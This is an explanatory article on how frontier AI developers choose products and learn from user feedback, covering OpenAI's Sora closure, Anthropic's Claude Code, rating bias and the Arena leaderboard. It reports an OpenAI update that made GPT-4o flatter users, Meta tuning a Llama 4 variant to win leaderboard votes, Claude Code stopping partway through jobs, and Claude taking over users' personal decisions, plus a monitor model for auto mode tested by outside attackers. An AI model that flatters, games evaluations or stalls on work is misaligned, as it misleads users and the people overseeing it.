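# How frontier AI developers choose products and use user feedback alongside safety constraints

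## What is a frontier AI product, and who works on it?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. These companies sell or give away access to their models through products such as chatbots and programming tools. They keep changing the products, often several times a year, as they learn how people use them and what goes wrong.

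The best-known product is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022. A year later it had 100 million weekly users, according to Gergely's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). CTV News reported that OpenAI counted 900 million in late February 2026 and announced at the end of July that ChatGPT had passed a billion. On 29 September, the day of its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave the figure as 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

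Far fewer people use OpenAI's tools for work. A Chinese news item on the same conference, 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), reports 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office tasks and programming, and 2.5 million businesses using OpenAI products of any kind. By early December, more than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report, so roughly eleven in twelve used it free. Advertising helps pay for free use, and the rest of OpenAI's income comes from subscriptions, business contracts and metered use by other companies' software, as OpenAI explains in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. All of these counts are OpenAI's own.

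### The model, the product and the safeguards

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input (such as a question, a photograph or a file of code) into an output. The product is what the developer builds around the model to make it useful. A chatbot adds a window to type in and a record of the conversation. A coding agent adds access to a programmer's files and a way to run commands, so the model can work through many steps without a person typing between steps. A programming interface (API) adds very little. It lets other companies' software send requests to the model, and those companies pay based on how much they use it.

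AI products and models do not correspond one to one. Dots, an assistant that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, keeps working while its user is away. It runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). It uses the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, as Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). OpenAI also began selling an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-6 Astra, a new product that uses the existing model and runs up to eight times as fast for six times the price. GPT-6.1 Sol, introduced the same day, is a new model, close to GPT-6 Astra in ability at a fifth of the price.

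Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from doing harm. Some are trained into the model, making it likely to decline certain requests. Others operate outside it, and the most important of these is the safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it scores as risky. Someone who receives a refusal often cannot tell which kind of safeguard produced it, but the developer can, and the difference matters a good deal when the refusal was a mistake. Developers can also vary outer safeguards between customers without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to security professionals who qualify.

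### One update, from training to release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the company changes a model. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update that had caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users.

Developers start with a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. A base model can write fluently, but it is as likely to continue a question with more questions as to answer it. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves and what it will help with. OpenAI does this in two stages. It first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights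 to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

The scores are known as reward signals, and OpenAI uses many at once. Among the things it wants to reward are correct answers, helpful answers, safe answers, answers that users like, and answers that follow its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The relative weight of these signals shapes the result as much as the choice of signals does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer scores answers for accuracy and brevity and adds the two together. A long answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity; a short one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total, the long answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the short answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and a developer who only wanted to trim the model's answers has also begun to train it to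 be less accurate. (Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can serve as a reward signal too. The flattering update introduced one, along with several other changes, and OpenAI thinks that it probably added to the flattery.)

A typical update to ChatGPT combines many such adjustments. OpenAI tests them separately, then merges them into one model and evaluates the combination. The developer next adds the system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's conversation, such as what tone to use or when to search the web. If the product uses safeguard classifiers, the developer also adds them around the model at this point. The new version then goes through automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks and a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. If the results satisfy the people in charge, the company releases it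 to everyone, usually over a day or more.

Some products reach the public earlier than this, as a research preview, which is a release that the developer labels as unfinished, uses to gather feedback, and may withdraw. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Labs*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, started as a research preview and was a billion-dollar product six months later.

The layers differ greatly in how fast a developer can change them. A system prompt is only text. In April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and had a revised system prompt in place late that night. The new prompt reduced the flattery but didn't eliminate it, because the effects of the training that caused it were still in the weights. On Monday the company began moving everyone back to the previous version of the model, which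 took about 24 hours, a pace it chose to keep the service stable. Both fixes were quick because rewording a prompt and restoring an existing model require no training.

Classifiers fall in between. A developer can change the score at which a classifier blocks a request about as fast as it can edit a prompt, but if the classifier was not trained to distinguish a chemistry student's request from a poisoner's, someone has to collect examples and retrain it. Fresh post-training is slower still. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, or one every ten weeks, though that interval includes testing and waiting as well as training, so it is only a rough guide to how long the work takes. Training a new base model is the slowest change and can occupy a large data centre for months.

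### Who does the work

OpenAI's division of labour goes back to the summer of 2020, when the company had just finished training the text model GPT-3 and formed a group called Applied to build an API for selling access to it. Evan Morikawa, who joined that October and later managed about half of the group's engineers, told Gergely that OpenAI then had about 150 staff, nearly all of them researchers, and that Applied was a handful of people. By November 2023, Applied had 130 engineers and about 20 product managers and designers, in a company of about 700.

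In Morikawa's summary, Research trains the models and Applied builds products on them. Research had separate teams for training the base model, post-training, alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend), and images and sound. But OpenAI had decided against having researchers finish a model and then hand it to other people to commercialise. ChatGPT began in the summer of 2022 with a few engineers, designers and researchers in one room, together with Greg Brockman, the company's president. The product team that grew out of that group still included researchers, most of them from post-training, who ran their own A/B tests.

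One of Morikawa's examples shows the reason for mixing them. "How can ChatGPT produce more concise outputs?" reads like an ordinary feature request, but the length of an answer depends mostly on how the model was post-trained, which the engineers who build the app cannot change on their own. Morikawa was describing a team he helped run, at the end of a very good year for it, so his account may be flattering, but that does not affect the technical point.

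OpenAI later put its products under a CEO of Applications, Fidji Simo. When Simo stepped down for health reasons in July 2026, Brockman kept the product responsibilities he had taken on during her medical leave, and the company did not plan to hire a successor, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), which relays a CNBC report based on unnamed sources.

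Anthropic instead separates experimental products from established ones. Its Labs team started with two members in mid-2024, according to *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (Field, 2026). The company expanded the team in January 2026, and Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, stepped down as chief product officer to help lead it. Labs looks for things that Claude, Anthropic's model, has only just become able to do, and tests unpolished products based on them with early users. A separate Product organisation under Ami Vora makes the successful ones dependable for millions of customers. Anthropic described Labs as "the team behind Claude Code, MCP, and Cowork" in a post quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Makes Leadership Changes for Labs Expansion* (2026). MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and Cowork is a desktop agent released as a research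 preview the day before the reorganisation.

Developers also have to decide what a model should be like to talk to. At OpenAI, employees called model designers do part of this job. They know the Model Spec well and test each new version at length before launch to judge whether its answers come across as helpful and respectful. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and acknowledges that they involve "judgment and taste". In April 2025, it released a new model because the metrics looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

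Safety teams measure whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, attack their own company's products to find weaknesses, and build safeguards. Where these teams belong in the company is disputed. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that both accounts have senior staff now holding responsibility for separate subjects. OpenAI says that its leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts disagree about whether a single team still covers all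 these subjects. The reporting lines do not show whether any of these people can block a launch.

### How this differs from ordinary software

When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code, which a person wrote for a purpose. A model's behaviour comes from training, and the developer has to try the model to find out how it behaves. OpenAI tested the separate ingredients of its April 2025 update and each looked like an improvement, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users. Developers can also be surprised by how people use a model. OpenAI wrote at the time that people had started to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen much of even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This uncertainty matters commercially too. Anthropic has a team that experiments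 with new Claude models to find out what they can do, which it would need less if it already knew.

The other difference is that many products share one model. Ordinary programs share components too, but an engineer can normally change one function of a shared component and leave the others alone. Post-training is much less precise, as the example of accuracy and brevity shows. A change made for the chatbot also affects the coding agent and every outside company whose software calls the same version of the model. A developer can limit this effect by giving each product its own system prompt, or by leaving some products on an older version, though it then has several models to test and maintain. Commercial pressure favours more sharing. In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups because its general-purpose models had started to run robots,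 as Shao reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026).

Scale makes both problems worse. Staff who test a new model by hand before launch will almost certainly never encounter a fault that appears in one conversation in a million. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the same fault would appear about 1,200 times in the first week, even if each user had only one conversation.

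## How do developers decide which products to build?

A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than its developer has the staff or chips to turn into products, so most ideas never get built. Developers' explanations of some choices and reporters' reconstructions of others point to several recurring factors: a new ability in the model, a tool that employees keep using, how much a product earns for the computing power it uses, pressure from rivals, and who pays. Nearly all of these factors affected Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI videos, in under six months.

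### New abilities looking for a use

OpenAI's Sora app grew out of its long-term effort to simulate the physical world. Its first video model, Sora, appeared in February 2024. Sora 2 came out on 30 September 2025 and followed the laws of physics more closely. For example, a missed basketball shot bounced off instead of teleporting into the hoop, as it might have in older models. Sora 2 could also place a real person in any scene after one short recording of their face and voice. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the Sora team wrote that its members had played with this "upload yourself" feature for several months and "all had a blast with it", and they concluded that a social app was the best way to experience it. They did not describe the app as a response to a problem that users had.

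Bill Peebles, who led the team, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that OpenAI also wanted society to get used to the technology in steps, instead of "dropping bombshells on the world" after a research breakthrough. This safety argument concerns when to release a capability, and it would support many products other than a social video feed.

At Anthropic, some product teams start work on a product before models are capable enough to support it. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, argues for building products that do not yet fully work, so that they are ready when the next model closes the gap, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*. An AI Engineer profile describes a small-scale experiment that Wu began in October 2024 with Excalidraw, a drawing program, in which each new model got further but still fell short.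 Rerunning a saved failed attempt on each new model gives a product manager an easy way to learn whether something has become possible.

Designing for the next model also affects what engineers leave out. According to Blockchain News's summary of Wu's advice, an elaborate workaround for a weakness in today's model becomes a burden once the weakness is gone. Anthropic cut a fifth of its system prompting when Claude Opus 4.6 arrived. By July 2026 the Claude Code team had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80 per cent for the newest models, though older models still get the full prompt, according to Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), the transcript of a public interview with Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar. Worked examples had helped older models, but the newer ones were more inventive without them. Long lists of prohibitions could also confuse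 the newer models when a user's request conflicted with them.

The approach depends on forecasting what future models will be able to do, and Anthropic is better placed to do this than its customers are. Wu told Willison that product and research staff meet often to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do. A start-up building on Claude has to guess what those models will be capable of. Wu also thinks people can take the approach too far. In remarks summarised in Podcast Digest's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*, she said it is easy to design for an imagined, enormously strong model and harder to get the most out of the current one.

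### Tools that staff keep using

Claude Code started as an internal tool. Anthropic's employees had access to it in the autumn of 2024, according to AI Engineer. Wu, who had joined that August to connect model research with customers' needs, used it to build small applications for analysing user feedback, run evaluations that showed which benchmarks the company should trust, and make training environments for models. She spent hundreds of hours building these projects with prompts, without writing the code by hand.

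Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025, mentioning it in one bullet point of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet announcement. The tool needed close supervision at first. Wu remembers reading every permission request carefully and often saying no.

The team now releases each new feature first to everyone at Anthropic and to some early customers whom Wu values for blunt criticism. The feature goes on general release only if it reaches a set number of active users and a set level of retention (the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month). Wu did not give the figures. She argues that the rule gives every engineer a known target and also enforces polish, because people abandon unpolished features. Such a filter has become more useful as coding agents have made features faster to build. Wu estimates that turning an idea into a working version used to take six to twelve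 months and now takes perhaps a week, so a team can easily build more than its users could want.

Developers can also decide to improve a feature because people use it, even if a manager doubted its value. Wu saw little point in "remote control", which lets people direct a Claude Code session on their own computer from a phone, because she ran her tasks in the cloud. Many of her colleagues loved it. After the release, users told her that every night they plugged in their laptops, opened several sessions and steered them from the couch. The team is now developing the feature further.

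Anthropic's product managers also test their ideas themselves. In *Product development in the agentic era*, Yan describes building working agents on unreleased versions of Anthropic's programming interface. Her team redesigned parts of the interface several times as a result, and she thinks weeks of reviewing documents would not have revealed the same faults.

Safety affected the timing of at least one of these features. Auto mode lets Claude Code work without asking permission at each step, while a second model judges every action and stops the suspicious ones. Anthropic's staff used it from January 2026, and the public got it on 24 March. While developing it, the company built thousands of tests and hired outsiders to try to trick the agent into doing harm. Wu said the team had fixed nearly everything they found, though she did not claim that auto mode catches every problem. Auto mode also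 supports another product, Claude Tag, an assistant that works in a team's Slack channels and acts unprompted. Shihipar credits auto mode for Claude Tag's success. By the time of the interview, an internal version of Claude Tag was producing 65 per cent of the accepted code changes in Anthropic's product engineering team.

Employees of an AI company are not typical users, though. Wu's example is Claude Code's dedicated tool for editing files, which lets the program show each change and ask for approval. Wu and many of her colleagues use auto mode and don't need the tool, but she keeps it because new users like it. If the team had looked only at retention among employees, it would have had reason to remove the tool. Claude Tag has a similar problem. It works best when it can search most of a company's channels, as it can at Anthropic, but many companies' channels are less open.

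Judging products by whether employees keep using them can also screen out good features without anyone noticing. If employees stop using a feature that teachers or nurses would have liked, Anthropic won't release it or learn of the mistake unless an early customer speaks up. Employees presumably don't pay for their own use either, so their continued use doesn't show that a product covers its costs.

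Retention also doesn't measure whether a product is good for its users. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made himself use TikTok to learn from it while the company was building Sora. He began with ten minutes before bed and ended up at three hours on a Saturday afternoon, enjoying it "like a drug". He then deleted the app, but until that point his use would have counted as strong retention.

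OpenAI also tested Sora on its staff, releasing the app to all employees one week before the public launch. The team reported that colleagues were making new friends at the company through it, but the public's enthusiasm faded within months. A one-week trial cannot show whether people will still use an app after a month, so this counts more against trusting staff excitement than against Anthropic's rule.

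### What a product earns for its computing power

Every frontier developer is short of the specialised chips that run its models, and a chip rendering a free video is unavailable to a business that would pay to use it. Sora used a great many of these chips. OpenAI first offered it free, by invitation, in the United States and Canada, and it passed a million downloads in under five days. By the end of the year, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, OpenAI had limited free users to six videos a day because, as Peebles put it, "our GPUs are melting". Google restricted its image generator, Nano Banana Pro, similarly at about the same time. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

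Sora's downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January, according to TechCrunch figures cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that users peaked at about a million and then fell to around 500,000. The Journal put the cost at about $1 million a day. If that still held after half the users had left, each remaining user cost about $2 a day, or $60 a month, three times the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) quotes a Forbes estimate of $15 million a day. The two estimates are too far apart for either to deserve much weight, but both imply that Sora lost a lot of money.

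OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. The app shut down on 26 April and the API was due to follow on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The company also dropped the idea of video generation inside ChatGPT. The Disney deal ended before any money was paid.

OpenAI's brief official explanation was that it was narrowing its focus as demand for computing power grew, and that the Sora researchers would continue simulation work for robotics. "It's always about compute," Altman said in an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He said OpenAI needed to concentrate its chips and product staff on the next generation of models and the agents they would power. He compared the decision to the time of GPT-3, when OpenAI closed several projects that were working well, including robotics, to put all its effort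 into one that was working better.

The Wall Street Journal agrees with Altman about the chips, reporting that OpenAI wanted the capacity for coding and business products built on its next model, code-named Spud, and that pressure from Anthropic made the need urgent. The Decoder's summary also lists copyright trouble and a worry inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would hurt its brand. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* concludes from the same Journal article that neither running costs nor copyright claims were the motive. These accounts are compatible because Sora's running costs mattered mainly in that coding and business products could make better use of the same chips. On that reasoning, OpenAI might have closed the app even if it had broken even.

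The role of safety in OpenAI's decision to close Sora is less clear. In *Sora 2*, published on launch day, Altman promised that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that the app had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. OpenAI announced the closure six days before the six-month mark, so no member of the public had yet had the app long enough to make that judgment. The company had also promised to poll users about their wellbeing, but its explanation for the closure was about computing power and did not mention any poll results. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* points out that closing Sora removed a whole category of copyright and safety exposure before a possible public share offering. This benefited OpenAI, but it may not have been a reason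 for the closure.

Altman did give one motive related to users' interests, for the narrower decision of whether to put Sora into ChatGPT. OpenAI had discussed this before chips ran short. In iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), he said that it would have created incentives leading to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". He seems to have meant the competition for attention that he had encountered on TikTok. He still put computing power first among his reasons, and he was speaking after the fact.

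Closing the app also did not undo its effects. It had led people to doubt whether any video in their feeds was real, including footage of war. A critic named Gregory said "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone" in a Verge article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Anthropic has rationed computing power too. According to Podcast Digest's summary of Wu's interview, it restricted the use of its subscriptions through certain outside tools because it could not afford to subsidise the way those tools used the model, and it prioritised its own products and metered API.

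### From side quests to a single application

The week before the closure, Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told staff that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. In a memo seen by the Wall Street Journal and described by TechSpot, Simo complained that spreading its efforts across too many apps was slowing OpenAI down. The remedy was to merge ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, into one desktop application. Simo wrote publicly on 19 March that companies alternate between exploring and refocusing, and that Codex was a bet that deserved more investment.

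OpenAI scaled back other projects in the same weeks. It stopped handling purchases in ChatGPT to focus on helping people browse for products, and it reportedly paused a planned sexual-content mode for adults.

In June the Financial Times spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees and reported that OpenAI had another motive, which was to increase revenue before selling shares to the public. Its executives had come to see ChatGPT, which most people use for free, as a way to introduce customers to more valuable products. "Chat is dead," a senior employee told the newspaper, in a report relayed by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people were chatting with ChatGPT at the time, so the remark was probably about where OpenAI expected to make money.

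The merged application, released on 9 July, combined ordinary chat, Codex and a new agent, ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work gathers material from a user's files and apps, produces documents, spreadsheets and websites, and can work on a project for hours. It used the new GPT-5.6 models, whose release the Trump administration had temporarily delayed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reported that more than 5 million people were using Codex every week. OpenAI also began retiring the separate Atlas browser, which the merger was meant to absorb. The result was not obviously simpler for customers. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) described a "jumble" of model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers that people had to work out for themselves.

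On 29 September OpenAI launched more than twenty products and features, many of them for agents with ongoing responsibilities. Its always-on assistant, Dots, connects to more than 4,000 apps, takes instructions by text message or in Slack, and learns its owner's preferences from feedback, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). ChatGPT Space gives colleagues and their dots a shared place to work. The pricing fits the search for revenue. 凤凰网 reported that Dots went first to subscribers on two of the more expensive plans, and that a new $500 plan offers 25 times the usage of the standard plan.

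Smaller decisions came from users. Altman opened the event by saying that people had posted thousands of requests on Twitter and that OpenAI tried to read them all. He then listed three for Codex: a Linux version, projects that span several folders, and use from a phone. Requests like these can improve an existing product, but they had little to do with closing Sora or merging the apps.

OpenAI built protections into Dots, limited what a dot can reach, and included a step for reviewing and approving its actions. In the same week, it said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, then its most advanced model, because of security concerns (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*). Safety therefore affected which model customers got and how much an agent could do alone. It does not appear to have affected the decision to build agents, though an agent acting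 on someone's behalf can do damage that a video app cannot. Axios had warned in March that the move would replace Sora's legal risks with new ones that no court had tested.

### Rivals

Several of the September launches resembled existing products. Scribner describes Dots as a competitor to Muse, a popular app from Meta. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compares Dots to Muse, Grok Bots and OpenClaw, whose creator OpenAI had hired in February. iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent with GPT-5.6 models* notes that ChatGPT Work, which launched in July, was an obvious counterpart to Anthropic's Cowork.

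Similarity between products is poor evidence on its own that one developer copied another. Once models can work for hours without help, every developer can see that an always-on assistant is possible, and several will build one at about the same time. There is better evidence that competition influenced decisions about Sora and the merged application. In Sora's case, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's progress drove OpenAI's decision about its chips, and the Financial Times tied the merged application to competition for business clients.

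In remarks collected by Buteau, Wu says that Anthropic's team does not plan around competitors, because a company that watches them ends up "perpetually two weeks, or like, a month behind". This is easier to say at a company that rivals are chasing. Competition could still influence the team indirectly, since a team that values speed may have rivals in mind without copying their features.

### Who pays

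ChatGPT's free users take up chips without paying for them, so OpenAI has turned to advertising. When it announced tests of adverts in January 2026, it said they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. In March it was still testing adverts alongside conversations in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT, and by the autumn it described advertising as one of the ways it funds free use.

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, saying that Claude would carry no adverts and that advertisers would not influence its responses. It argued that advertising rewards a company for keeping people in the conversation, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. It promised to explain its reasons if it later changed its mind. Refusing adverts also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers and has far fewer free users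 to support.

OpenAI made much the same argument about incentives when it launched Sora. It wrote that many problems with other apps come from business models that reward decisions "at odds with user wellbeing", and that its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded supply. OpenAI was writing about a video feed, and adverts beside a chatbot's answers may not have the same effect. But an advertising business earns more when people spend longer in the product, whatever its managers intend, and this gives a product team with a revenue target a reason to increase that time.

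Charging for use creates an incentive for inefficiency, because a developer that bills by the amount of text its model processes earns more when an agent takes a roundabout route. But customers see the bill. Altman promoted GPT-5.6 Sol as 54 per cent more efficient on coding tasks because "every enterprise now is thinking about spend", as he told CNBC in an interview quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). People using a free, ad-funded chatbot get no bill and have no easy way to tell whether an answer was longer than it needed to be.

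## How do developers learn what users want?

Developers learn about their users mostly from indirect evidence, such as whether people rate a response thumbs up or down, which of two answers they pick, what they complain about in public, and whether they come back the next day. These signals come from different users at different times, and a company that overlooks this can improve its product for the wrong people.

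### Ratings

ChatGPT, Claude and many other chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. A click takes a second and shows staff exactly which answer pleased or annoyed someone, but few people click. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns in their conversations, or 0.6 per cent.

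A small sample of ratings would be fine if it were random, but users choose whether to rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10,000 conversations and satisfies the user in 7,000 of them. If 2 per cent of satisfied users and 0.5 per cent of dissatisfied users rate the answer, the developer receives 140 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down. About 90 per cent of the ratings are positive, although the chatbot satisfied the user in only 70 per cent of conversations.

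The error can change between versions because an update can change who rates. A constant error would matter less, since developers mostly want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Suppose the next version satisfies only 6,000 of 10,000 users, but 4 per cent of those 6,000 like it enough to click thumbs up. The developer gets 240 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so approval among raters rises to 92 per cent while satisfaction among all users falls to 60 per cent.

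Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the developer has only two counts (thumbs up and thumbs down) from which to estimate three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, how often they rate, and how often the others rate. The original 140 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down would also appear if 90 per cent of users were satisfied and both groups rated 1.55 per cent of the time.

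The bias can also run the other way. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that people rate mostly when something has broken. Swapping the two rating rates in the first example gives the same chatbot 35 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, and approval drops to 37 per cent. In their simulations, a simple average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that grouped conversations by topic and used prior knowledge of how often happy and unhappy users rate came within 4 to 13 points. Versions of the correction without that knowledge missed by 22 to 33 points.

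Users can give high ratings to conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, or in which Claude took over a personal decision, got higher approval than average. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users rate an answer by how it feels at the time, and may only learn later whether it was good advice.

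Users also show what they think of a response in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the tone of the programmers' replies and found a positive or negative signal in about 8 per cent of turns, 13 times as many as the buttons gave. Negative replies outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of user messages and suggests this is because satisfied users often just leave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that praise was rare in public chat logs and complaints were frequent later in conversations.

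OpenAI's results look very different. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify whether each user's next message expressed satisfaction, and by July 2025 good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. ChatGPT's users may be happier than programmers stuck on a bug, or the two classifiers may count different things. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI did not publish its classifier's instructions. Human judgments aren't a firm standard either. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, people who labelled the quality of the same interactions reached an agreement score of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

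### Choosing between two answers

Some chatbots occasionally show two answers to the same question and ask which one the user prefers. The developer learns how the same person compares the two answers, which a thumbs up doesn't show. The preferred answer may still be bad, and users may choose a longer or friendlier one without checking its facts.

Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, uses such choices to rank models from competing developers. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names and uses the votes to calculate a score for each model, on a scale like the one used for chess players. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, A is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent. Hiding the names stops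 voters from rewarding a favourite brand, but developers can still learn what voters like.

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 showed how much this can matter. A version of the Maverick model that Meta labelled "experimental" ranked second on LMArena, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public version noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta said it often tries out several variants. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

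Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. A developer that can test many versions and publish only the best score can get a higher score by luck alone. For example, if 27 equally good models each had a typical random error of 10 points in their scores (an invented figure), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. Even limited extra data could raise a model's result by up to 112 per cent on a test built from similar questions.

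Arena replied that the bias from picking the best score disappears quickly. New votes on a released model should pull a lucky score back down, but they would not correct the score of a model trained to write the way voters like, because voters would keep preferring its answers. Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which makes the advantage available to all but does not remove it.

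Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test unreleased models under anonymous labels, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. This rule covers what Meta did with Llama 4, but a developer can still tune a model to voters' tastes if it releases the same model it tested.

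Arena is now worth $1.7 billion and takes money from companies it ranks, according to Briefly's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, which summarises a TechCrunch piece. It is also expanding into tests of agents, coding and real-world tasks, where a charming style should count for less.

### Complaints, interviews and early customers

Developers can learn from complaints why users dislike something, which votes and ratings don't show. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that people hate it when Claude Code tells them it is time to sleep, or finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. Her team prioritizes these complaints and writes an automated test for each to catch the behavior if it returns in a later version. Wu said the tests do not cover everything.

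People rarely complain about something they enjoy, even if it is bad for them. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar". At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and had not begun searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

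Interviews let a developer ask follow-up questions. Wu talked to users and found out why they wanted to steer Claude Code from a phone, which a usage chart could not have shown. But interviews are expensive, and Nam and colleagues point out that interview findings often don't generalise to other users.

Business customers can test a model on work they already know well. Anthropic gives a small group of them access to each new model days before its release. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four companies that tried Claude Opus 4.6 this way:

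- Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, ran the model on its own set of legal tasks and asked experienced lawyers to try it. The model scored 90.2 per cent, the first from Anthropic to pass 90.
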